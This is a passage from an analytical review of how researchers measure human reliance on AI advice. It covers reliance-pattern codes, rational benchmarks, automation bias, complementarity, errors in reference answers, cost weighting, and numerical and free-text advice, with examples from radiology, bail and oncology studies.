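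Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, participants who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, so answering first may have helped them follow the AI at a better rate without helping them choose when to follow it.

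This last result is the least secure. The definition of reliance requires a first judgment, which participants who saw the prediction from the start never gave, so their reliance level can only be estimated. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with a different approximation and report the opposite ordering, with a better reliance loss for those who saw the prediction from the start. They nevertheless state that the analysis confirms their conclusions, so the appendix may just be badly worded.

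### What the rational decision-maker has to know

The benchmark is only as reasonable as its assumptions about what people believe, what they want and what they can see.

It assumes that the rational decision-maker knows how the experiment generates its cases and how often each party is right in each situation. Participants rarely know this. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether asking prices were reasonable. Some could see two separate AI assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. They followed the overall advice more often when the two assessments agreed, but the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. A decision-maker who knew this would ignore the agreement. Participants had no obvious way of knowing it, and agreement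 between assessments based on different evidence would normally suggest that the advice was right.

Participants' beliefs can be reasonable because of what the researchers told them. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, for example, the volunteers had read that dengue was rare, and a benchmark based on the patients shown would penalize them for believing it.

Payoffs raise a similar problem because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the researcher may assume a different utility function from the participant's. An online worker paid a fixed fee may prefer finishing quickly to being right slightly more often, and a doctor may consider a missed disease worse than a false alarm. Either could depart from the benchmark without making a mistake by their own standards.

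The hardest assumption to check is which signals the person could use. Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker makes perfect use of everything on the screen. They therefore argue that an explanation derived from the case and the AI's answer can't change what the rational decision-maker does. But such an explanation can help people a great deal. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that says whether a maze has a route to the exit. A person who sees only "yes" has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if the AI also draws the route, she can check it in seconds. The rational decision-maker doesn't need the drawing, so the benchmark is the same either way. A person who only lacked the time to check the answer may therefore appear to have poor discrimination.

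Fok and Weld argue that explanations produce complementarity only when they let people verify an answer. In their list of 29 results from earlier studies, all five with verifiable explanations achieved complementarity, while 21 of the other 24 did not. The remaining three did, but people performed as well when they saw only the AI's advice and its confidence. This pattern supports their theory, although they decided themselves which explanations counted as verifiable.

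Estimating the benchmark from data is also difficult when every case is different. Guo and colleagues' main method assumes that signals and answers are related exactly as they are in the observed cases. If each case has its own signal, their rational decision-maker in effect knows which answer is right. The decision-maker's score is then the share of cases in which at least one party was right, which is the same hindsight standard that the framework was meant to replace. They recognise that this score is an upper bound, and they calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases.

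Possible benchmarks can differ widely, as they do for the knee MRI data. The radiologists followed the AI in 67 of their 507 disagreements with it, and 1,196 of their 1,548 final decisions were correct. This table compares that total with what a rational decision-maker could have achieved under two extreme assumptions.

| Correct decisions | Nothing distinguishes the scans | Every scan reveals who is right |
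|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline (R∅) | 1,242 | 1,242 |
| Rational benchmark (R) | 1,242 | 1,465 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark (Rᵐ) | 1,189 | 1,248 |
| Behavioural performance (B) | 1,196 | 1,196 |
| Lost through the wrong rate (R − Rᵐ) | 53 | 217 |
| Lost through the wrong cases (Rᵐ − B) | −7 | 52 |

The −7 reflects the radiologists' slight advantage over blind switching. Under both assumptions, they lost more accuracy by following the AI too rarely than by following it on the wrong scans. But the estimated loss is four times as large under one assumption as under the other, and the true loss could be anywhere in between. The calculation also treats the 12 radiologists as one person, although any who were more accurate than the AI may have been right to ignore it most of the time.

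### From a pattern to a state of mind

If an outcome can't show whether a decision was reasonable, it is even less likely to show what caused the decision. This matters for the bias labels that Cabitza and colleagues attach to the patterns, especially the label "automation bias" for pattern 100.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that automation bias requires accessible evidence against the automated advice. Their example is a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction although the flight instruments visibly contradict it. If no instrument contradicted it, the pilot would make the same error but wouldn't be biased. They count evidence as accessible if someone with the right expertise for the role could recognise it as contradictory if they made the effort. This excludes information in a system that the operator has no time to search.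 Errors caused by an unreasonable workload don't count as automation bias either.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they regard as a kind of negligence, people follow the system's advice without checking the evidence. In the strong form, people are aware of the evidence and still defer to the system.

Researchers can look for the weak form by recording what people check. In one experiment that the paper describes, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with the help of software. In simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased errors of commission (acting on the wrong advice) by 65.8% compared with no software, partly because students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. A reliance pattern doesn't include what a student checked, so a student who checked everything and was still misled would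 have the same code.

Jovchevski and colleagues are less careful about the strong form of automation bias. They discuss an experiment in which 28 pathology experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts switched from their own assessment to the AI's 67 times. This improved the result in 29 cases and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues classify those 38 cases, 7% of all the estimates, as strong automation bias.

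But the experts may have had the same reasons for switching in the 29 cases that turned out well. Counting only the 38 harmful switches as bias makes the diagnosis depend on the outcome. Applied to the 80/60 example, the same method would classify 12% of decisions by someone who always follows the AI as strong automation bias, even though no other strategy is as accurate. The split between 38 and 29 is also too even to show that switching did more harm than good overall. If the 67 switches were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share that did harm would run from about 45% to 69%.

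The paper considers the objection that such people may be deferring rationally because they lack confidence in their own judgment. It replies that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, regardless of the user's self-confidence. Calibration may be defined that way, but the count is still unjustified. Whether trust matches a system's abilities depends on its performance over many cases, so a single wrong answer can't show that someone trusted it too much.

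Their second reply is an example in which a loan officer tentatively judges that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income can repay, but an AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's data include too few people with such incomes, but he defers to it because it has usually been right. This does look like bias, and would even if the applicant later defaulted. The example is convincing because the officer knew about the AI's weakness, and the pathology count lacks that kind of information.

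An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which the paper also cites, provides better evidence. Participants judged whether another player would cooperate before deciding whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice from an expert had no significant effect. Because the experiment varied the source of the advice, it can show that the AI label influenced people, which a table of outcomes can't do.

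People may also follow advice they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because it reduced their professional risk. If such a judge gave up a correct judgment for the tool's wrong one, the pattern would be 100, but the cause would be self-protection, not automation bias.

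### Why outcome tables remain useful

Defenders of outcome tables can reply that a hospital can know that a radiologist missed a lesion without knowing why. The tables require only a reference answer and a record of what people decided, not a theory of what they believed, wanted or noticed. Two researchers with the same data will get the same counts, whereas the benchmarks in the knee example differ by 223 correct decisions.

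A designer can also use the counts to see where errors arise. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding the AI introduced about twice as many errors as it prevented. The share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the simplest display to 66.9% with the most detailed. Participants followed correct advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). The extra information therefore made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot.

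Raees and Papangelis defend the usual standard more directly. They argue that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests may perform well but are merely complying with it. A person who always agrees with the AI contributes nothing to the decision, and if her role is to catch its errors, a low RSR correctly shows that she isn't doing so. In the 80/60 example, though, she has no way to catch them, so the fault lies with the arrangement. In the used-car experiment, always following the AI would have given 75% accuracy, higher than any group achieved.

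Adding RAIR and RSR together settles part of the dispute. All four strategies in the 80/60 table have a sum of 1, the baseline for blind switching, and luck affects a sum over hundreds of decisions less than it affects the judgment of a single decision. But the sum doesn't show which of the four strategies is best, because that depends on how often each party is right when they disagree and on what else the person could have known.

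### Complementarity as evidence about a process

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that complementarity also depends on hindsight, because researchers can establish it only after they have the correct answers. It can't help a radiologist decide whether to trust the AI on the scan in front of her. Complementarity is purely relative, so a poor team can achieve it if the person and the AI are each even worse alone. It also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the effort it took.

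On one view, complementarity is better understood as evidence that a particular way of combining people and AI is reliable, rather than as a goal in itself. This view draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually gives correct results. A patient who receives a diagnosis can't check whether it is right, but she can reasonably accept it if it came from a process with a good record. Past complementarity is part of that record because it suggests that neither the doctor nor the AI would have done as well alone.

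They call complementarity "evidential rather than constitutive". As evidence, it counts for more if the gain is large, persists when the AI changes, and doesn't depend on exhausting the people involved. Other evidence includes whether the AI was tested on similar patients, whether its users were properly trained, and whether anyone monitors its errors.

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is neither sufficient nor necessary for reliability. To show that it isn't necessary, they cite an AI that makes no errors, which no team could outperform, and set this case aside as "degenerate". The 80/60 example shows that the exception is much broader. That AI is wrong in one case in five, but a person who can't tell which cases those are can do no better than follow it. A lack of complementarity may therefore mean that the team used its information badly, or that no more useful information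 was available.

Judging a process by its record, as they propose, is a sensible way to use outcomes because it doesn't count each wrong answer as a failure of reasoning. But they don't specify how much weight each kind of evidence should receive, so a hospital whose team achieved complementarity but whose staff had little training would still have to decide whether the process was reliable enough.

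## Wrong reference answers, unequal costs and answers that are not binary

Every reliance pattern depends on a reference answer, which can be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong reference answer reverses all three digits of the code. Suppose a radiologist sees no lesion on a knee scan, the AI reports one, and she keeps her answer. If the reference answer is "lesion", the pattern is 010, and she seems to have rejected good advice. But if the knee is actually healthy, the pattern should be 101, and she was right to reject the advice. The same error swaps 011 with 100, 000 with 111, and 001 with 110.

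### How few errors could change a verdict

The knee MRI team did not achieve complementarity because its final decisions were correct 46 fewer times than the AI's advice. Recoding a case from 010 to 101 lowers the AI's count of correct answers by one and raises the team's by one. Recoding 24 of the 238 cases coded 010 would therefore reverse the result, and those 24 cases are only 1.6% of all decisions.

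| | Published counts | After moving 24 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 010 | 238 | 214 |
| Pattern 101 | 202 | 226 |
| Person alone | 1,181 (76.3%) | 1,205 (77.8%) |
| AI alone | 1,242 (80.2%) | 1,218 (78.7%) |
| Final decision | 1,196 (77.3%) | 1,220 (78.8%) |
| Complementarity | No | Yes |

This calculation is hypothetical. The published results of the knee study contain no evidence that these 24 reference answers were wrong, and the cases were chosen because they help the radiologists most. Errors among the cases coded 101 would instead make the team look better than it was.

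Errors spread at random would be less likely to change the conclusion. If a share *e* of reference answers is wrong, the expected gaps in accuracy between the team and the AI, and between the team and the person alone, both shrink to 1 − 2*e* times their true size. With 10% wrong, both gaps would on average look 20% too small but keep their direction.

Random errors in the reference answers also make people look worse at judging advice. Suppose people's true RAIR is 0.60, their true RSR is 0.70, and the AI is right in half of the cases where they disagree with it. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, the measured rates will be about 0.57 and 0.67, and their sum will fall from 1.30 to 1.24.

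Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. A wrong reference answer affects everyone who reads the scan, and 12 radiologists took part in the knee study. Two mislabelled scans could therefore account for all 24 cases if every radiologist had rejected the AI's advice on both.

The AI may also share the errors in the reference answers. The knee study used a simulated AI, whose 80% accuracy presumably refers to the same reference answers. On a mislabelled scan, such an AI would give the wrong diagnosis about four times in five and be scored as correct each time. A real AI trained on labels with the same systematic mistakes could repeat them and also be scored as correct. These shared errors make the AI look more accurate than it is and make justified overrides look like under-reliance.

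Independent experts could re-examine the scans, but checking only cases coded 010 would bias the result, because any errors they found in those reference answers would favour the radiologists. A fairer check would sample every pattern and hide who gave each answer.

### An accurate record of the wrong thing

A reference answer can be recorded correctly and still measure something other than what the decision-maker cares about. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, call this outcome measurement error. An AI usually predicts a proxy outcome that is easy to find in existing records, while people think about something broader, such as a defendant's risk to society.

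Young defendants are more likely to be re-arrested, so risk-assessment tools often rate them as high-risk. Judges sometimes release them anyway because they consider young people less culpable. If the police re-arrest such a defendant, a table based on re-arrest shows the judge rejecting correct advice, even if she expected the re-arrest and considered release fairer.

Proxies can also fail to measure the harm that people are trying to prevent. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in child welfare, predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have reported overriding it partly because they care more about whether the child is safe now. If a worker correctly recognises serious abuse but the child never enters foster care, her judgement counts as wrong in the table.

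Successful interventions cause a different error. Suppose a social worker investigates a family that the AI rates as low-risk, and the help she arranges prevents abuse. Two years later the child is still at home, so the AI's prediction seems correct and her decision to investigate seems mistaken. The more often her interventions succeed, the more she appears to under-rely on the AI. An AI trained on these records will also tend to underestimate the risk to the families that benefited most.

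Guerdan and colleagues warn that organisations may respond to this apparent under-reliance by pressing staff to follow a tool with the wrong goal. The warning is reasonable, but staff whose goal differs from the tool's can still be wrong to override it. A judge may release a young defendant because of his age or because she has underestimated the risk, and the pattern of agreement and correctness is the same in both cases. Asking her to predict re-arrest separately from deciding on release would help to distinguish these reasons.

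*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the list of problems to five and shows that which ones apply depends on whether the decision affects the outcome. Estimating the nutrients in a meal does not change what is in it, and diagnosing a lesion from an existing scan does not change the lesion, so only the gap between the proxy and the real target matters in these tasks.

Decisions about bail, lending and child welfare are harder to evaluate because they change what happens next. Researchers may also have outcomes for only some decisions (selective labels), and past decisions may have left some groups with few recorded outcomes (selection bias). Information missing from the records may have influenced both the decision and its result (confounding).

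This difference matters for complementarity. In a laboratory task, a doctor can use a test result that the AI lacks to correct the AI's mistakes. In a hospital, doctors will also have used such results to choose past treatments, which can distort the records used to evaluate both the doctor and the AI. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues found that only a small fraction of earlier experiments on human-AI decisions examined factors related to any of the five problems.

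Researchers can't test a proxy against the target directly, because nobody has recorded the target. One option is latent class analysis, which estimates the hidden truth from several imperfect indicators. It assumes that the indicators' errors are unrelated among cases with the same true answer. This assumption fails if two radiologists both miss faint lesions, or if one of the indicators is an AI trained on their diagnoses.

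### When experts supply the reference answer

When no test can establish the correct answer, researchers often compare the AI with experts. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* reports that AI systems agreed with tumour boards, the hospital teams that plan cancer treatment, in 62% to 76% of cases across several cancers. But different boards may recommend different treatments for the same patient, and lack of time, cognitive biases or a hospital's preferences can affect their decisions.

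Some disagreements are about values as much as facts. In one study of gynaecological cancers, the AI consistently recommended more aggressive treatment than the tumour board. The review notes that human teams more often considered quality of life. A treatment that prolongs life but causes severe side effects may be right for one patient and wrong for another with the same tumour, and a reference answer that leaves out what the patient wants can't distinguish the two cases.

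Using a board's decision as the reference answer is especially misleading if the board has already seen the AI's advice. The final decision then matches the reference answer by definition, so the last digit is always 1. If the board gave up a good plan for the AI's bad one, the pattern would be 011, which Schemmer and colleagues call correct AI reliance.

The review's figures also call for some caution. It counts 29 studies, but several are themselves reviews, which its own criteria exclude. The study at the top of the range has a value of 0.764 for both raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, but kappa should normally be lower because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

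### Outcomes that are visible only after release

When a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, researchers can learn how he would behave after release only if she releases him. Suppose she first favours unconditional release but then follows the AI's advice to require cash bail, a deposit he must pay to go free. The pattern is 011 if he would have committed a crime after an unconditional release and 100 if he would not. Researchers cannot tell which pattern applies because she did not release him unconditionally.

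Leaving out cases with unknown outcomes creates another distortion. When the AI recommends cash bail and the judge initially favours release, the only cases left would be those where she rejected the advice. She would appear never to accept such advice, however often she did.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that researchers can still measure whether the advice reduces errors overall. They analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA is an algorithm that scores a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In the trial, the judge received this recommendation in a random subset of hearings.

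An invented example shows how their method works:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 140 | 120 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 530 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 350 |

Random assignment means both groups should contain the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. With the advice, the judge gave signature bonds to 30 fewer of these people, so she must have required cash bail from 30 more. Researchers can't tell how many of the 300 or 350 cash-bail decisions were unnecessary, but they know this number rose by 30. Signature bonds that led to a new crime fell by 20, so total errors rose by 10.

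The calculation assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, the judge told a defendant about his risk score and the defendant behaved differently as a result. The calculation also assumes that advice in one case does not change the judge's decisions in later ones.

In the actual trial, the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time when she couldn't see it and 76% of the time when she could. Seeing it made her require cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it (52%, up from 43%) and less often when it did not (11%, down from 15%). The recommendations influenced her decisions, but the overall rates of cash bail and errors hardly changed.

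Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate how the PSA would have performed if it had made decisions alone, which it never did. The defendant's behaviour showed who was right when the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, but not when the PSA recommended a signature bond and she required cash bail. The second kind of disagreement occurred in 89 of the 943 hearings without visible advice. Considering every possible outcome for such cases gives a range for the PSA's accuracy relative to the judge's.

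Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone had a significantly higher error rate than the judge for missed court dates and new violent crimes. It tended to recommend cash bail for more people who did not need it. But Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct decision only by what would happen on a signature bond. They would count cash bail as correct even for someone who would have committed the same crime on cash bail as on a signature bond.

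### Missed diseases and false alarms

In the invented bail example, the advice prevented 20 new crimes but caused 30 unnecessary cash-bail decisions. It increased the number of errors, but it still reduced overall harm if an unnecessary cash-bail decision is less than two-thirds as harmful as a new crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues set the cost of an unwarranted signature bond at 1 and let the cost of unnecessary cash bail vary. They can then test at which relative costs the judge would do better with the advice, at which without it, and at which the question stays open. Readers who disagree about the costs can therefore use the same results.

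Reliance patterns need similar treatment, because equal counts can involve very different harm. Suppose researchers test two ways of displaying an AI's advice and get the same total for every pattern. In each test, the advice corrects 40 errors and introduces 20. The table separates these changes by whether the patient has the disease.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| 011, disease present | 5 | 15 |
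| 011, disease absent | 35 | 25 |
| 100, disease present | 15 | 5 |
| 100, disease absent | 5 | 15 |
| Net change in correct decisions | +20 | +20 |
| Net change in missed diseases | +10 | −10 |
| Net change in false alarms | −30 | −10 |

If a missed disease is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, display A increases total harm by 70 units and display B reduces it by 110, even though accuracy, RAIR and RSR are the same for both. Display A would reduce total harm only if a missed disease were less than three times as harmful as a false alarm.

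To calculate the effect of advice on harm, researchers can split all eight patterns by the true answer and weight each group:

Harm avoided = c(miss) × G(disease) + c(false alarm) × G(no disease)

Here c is the cost of each kind of error. G is the number of decisions the person changed from wrong to right (001 and 011) minus the number she changed from right to wrong (100 and 110), counted separately for patients with and without the disease. If the team is compared with the AI instead of the unaided person, G becomes 001 + 101 − 010 − 110.

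Which advice a person should accept also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose an AI reports lesions that a radiologist can't see, and she knows that one in five of these reports is correct. Accepting five reports produces four false alarms, or 4 units of harm. Rejecting them misses one lesion, or 10 units. She should accept all five, although four of them will have the pattern 100, which would look like automation bias in an unweighted table.

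The eight published counts for the clinical datasets combine patients with and without disease, so readers can't make this calculation for them. The difference could be important in the European endoscopy study. Its simulated AI was designed to have 86% sensitivity, 75% specificity and 80% overall accuracy. At those rates, it would have produced about twice as many false alarms as missed diagnoses.

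### More than two possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, as in the scoring of ulcerative colitis, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. If a patient has dengue, a doctor might diagnose a cold and the AI might suggest influenza. If the doctor then switches to influenza, the pattern is 000, the same as if both had diagnosed a cold from the start.

Four of the eight patterns then have more than one meaning:

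| Pattern | Meaning with two possible answers | Additional meanings with several answers |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | All three answers are the same | She keeps a different wrong answer, switches to the AI's, chooses a third, or abandons a shared wrong answer for another |
| 001 | She abandons a wrong answer that the AI shared | She starts with a different wrong answer from the AI's and then finds the right one |
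| 010 | She keeps her wrong answer | She changes to another wrong answer despite correct advice |
| 100 | She switches to the AI's wrong answer | She switches to a wrong answer that the AI did not give |

There are eight combinations of correctness and agreement when a question has two possible answers, 14 when it has three and 15 when it has four or more. The conditions for complementarity still hold, because they depend only on whether each answer is correct. Measures of reliance must also account for agreement. For instance, pattern 100 should count as narrow over-reliance only when the final decision matches the AI's advice.

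RAIR and RSR also leave out disagreements in which both the person and the AI are wrong. These can be fairly common. Suppose a question has four possible answers, the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 60%, and their errors are independent. If all wrong answers are equally likely, neither is right in about 15% of their disagreements.

These cases can still show how persuasive the AI is. Researchers could report how often people switch to its answer when only the AI is right, when only the person is right, and when neither is. If people switch just as often when neither is right as when only the AI is right, they may be responding more to their own uncertainty than to the quality of the advice.

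A wrong reference answer has less predictable effects here too. If a doctor keeps her diagnosis when an AI disagrees, and the AI's diagnosis matches the wrong reference answer, the recorded pattern is 010. Correcting the reference answer changes the pattern to 101 if her diagnosis was right, or to 000 if both diagnoses were wrong.

Researchers can sometimes choose how many answers to distinguish. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* describes a study of 179 patients with stage II colon cancer, in which the options were observation and two kinds of chemotherapy. The AI agreed with the tumour board in 70.4% of cases, or 91.1% when researchers counted both kinds of chemotherapy as one answer. About 37 of the 53 disagreements were therefore over which chemotherapy to give, not whether to give any. Which figure is more useful depends on how much harm the wrong kind of chemotherapy would do.

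### Numerical estimates

For numbers, asking whether someone accepted or rejected the advice is often too crude, because people can move part of the way. Weight of advice, which Küper and colleagues used for their dermatologists, takes this into account:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI advice − first estimate|

Suppose a doctor estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray at 100 months, the AI estimates 120, and she settles on 112. The weight of advice is 12/20, or 0.6. A related measure, weight of own estimate, divides the distance between her final answer and the AI's by the distance between the two initial estimates, which gives 8/20, or 0.4.

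Because the formula uses absolute distances, the weight of advice would be 0.2 whether the doctor changed her estimate to 104, towards the AI's, or to 96, away from it. Campagner and colleagues state that a negative value suggests a person discarded the advice, but their formula can't produce one. Removing the absolute-value signs would distinguish movement towards the AI from movement away from it.

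The measure also breaks down when the first estimate and the advice are close. If they are identical, the denominator is zero. If they differ by one month and the doctor changes her estimate by five months after a second look, the weight is 5, even if the advice had nothing to do with the change.

Weight of advice measures influence, not accuracy. If the child's true bone age is 108 months, the doctor's first estimate was off by 8 months, the AI's by 12, and her final estimate by 4. Her estimate improved even though she moved it towards a less accurate one. The ideal weight would have been 0.4, which would have taken her to exactly 108.

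Sorting these estimates into right and wrong can give an absurd result. If researchers count anything within five months as correct, her pattern is 001. In the Dominance view, this pattern is beneficial under-reliance and is associated with extreme algorithmic aversion, even though she moved more than halfway towards the AI's answer.

Numerical estimates also allow complementarity through averaging, which yes-or-no answers do not. Suppose the doctor's errors have a standard deviation of 8 months and the AI's 4 months, both are right on average, and their errors are independent. The best fixed weight for the AI's advice is 8² / (8² + 4²), or 0.8. Using it on every X-ray reduces the standard deviation to about 3.6 months, better than either alone, because some of their errors cancel out. This works even if the doctor never knows which of the AI's estimates are wrong.

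Researchers should therefore report the size of the errors before and after the advice, along with the weight participants gave it. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half of the participants copied the AI and the rest ignored it.

### Advice in free text

A language model's advice may contain many separate claims, some right and some wrong. Suppose a doctor writes a treatment plan, asks a language model for advice and then revises the plan:

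| Part of the plan | First plan | AI advice | Final plan | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Right | Right | Right | 111 |
| Dose | Wrong | Right | Right | 011 |
| Necessary follow-up visit | Omitted | Included | Included | 011 |
| Unnecessary test | Omitted | Included | Included | 100 |

If a plan counts as correct only when every part is right, the overall pattern is 000, and the advice seems to have made no difference. Scoring each part separately shows that the advice corrected two mistakes and introduced one. It also shows that the doctor accepted every suggestion, so she did not distinguish the good ones from the bad one.

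This method works only if researchers can agree on the parts. Splitting "dose" into amount, frequency and duration could turn one correction into three. The parts may also depend on one another. If the doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis and then the treatment that follows from it, a simple count may treat her one mistaken judgment as several cases of over-reliance. The parts also need weights, because a wrong dose may matter far more than an unnecessary test.

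Studies of free-text advice often simplify it. In a 2025 study covered by the oncology review, researchers graded how well ChatGPT-4's recommendations for 25 patients with laryngeal cancer matched a tumour board's decisions. The match was complete in 72% of cases and partial in the rest, so agreement is either 72% or 100%, depending on whether partial matches count. The study did not measure reliance, because it did not examine what doctors decided after reading the AI's advice.

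The 2026 primary-care trial with hidden suggestions came closer to measuring reliance, but its analysis of wrong advice covered only the AI's main suggestion. This makes the comparison manageable, but it would miss cases where a physician rejected the main suggestion and found a useful idea elsewhere in the AI's response.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by planting a known error in otherwise sound advice. Half of the participants would receive the advice with the error, and half would receive the same text without it. If the error appeared in 30% of final plans in the first group and 5% in the second, the flawed advice would have raised the rate by about 25 percentage points. Planting a useful correction in the same way would show whether people accept good suggestions more readily than bad ones, without requiring a reference answer for every sentence.
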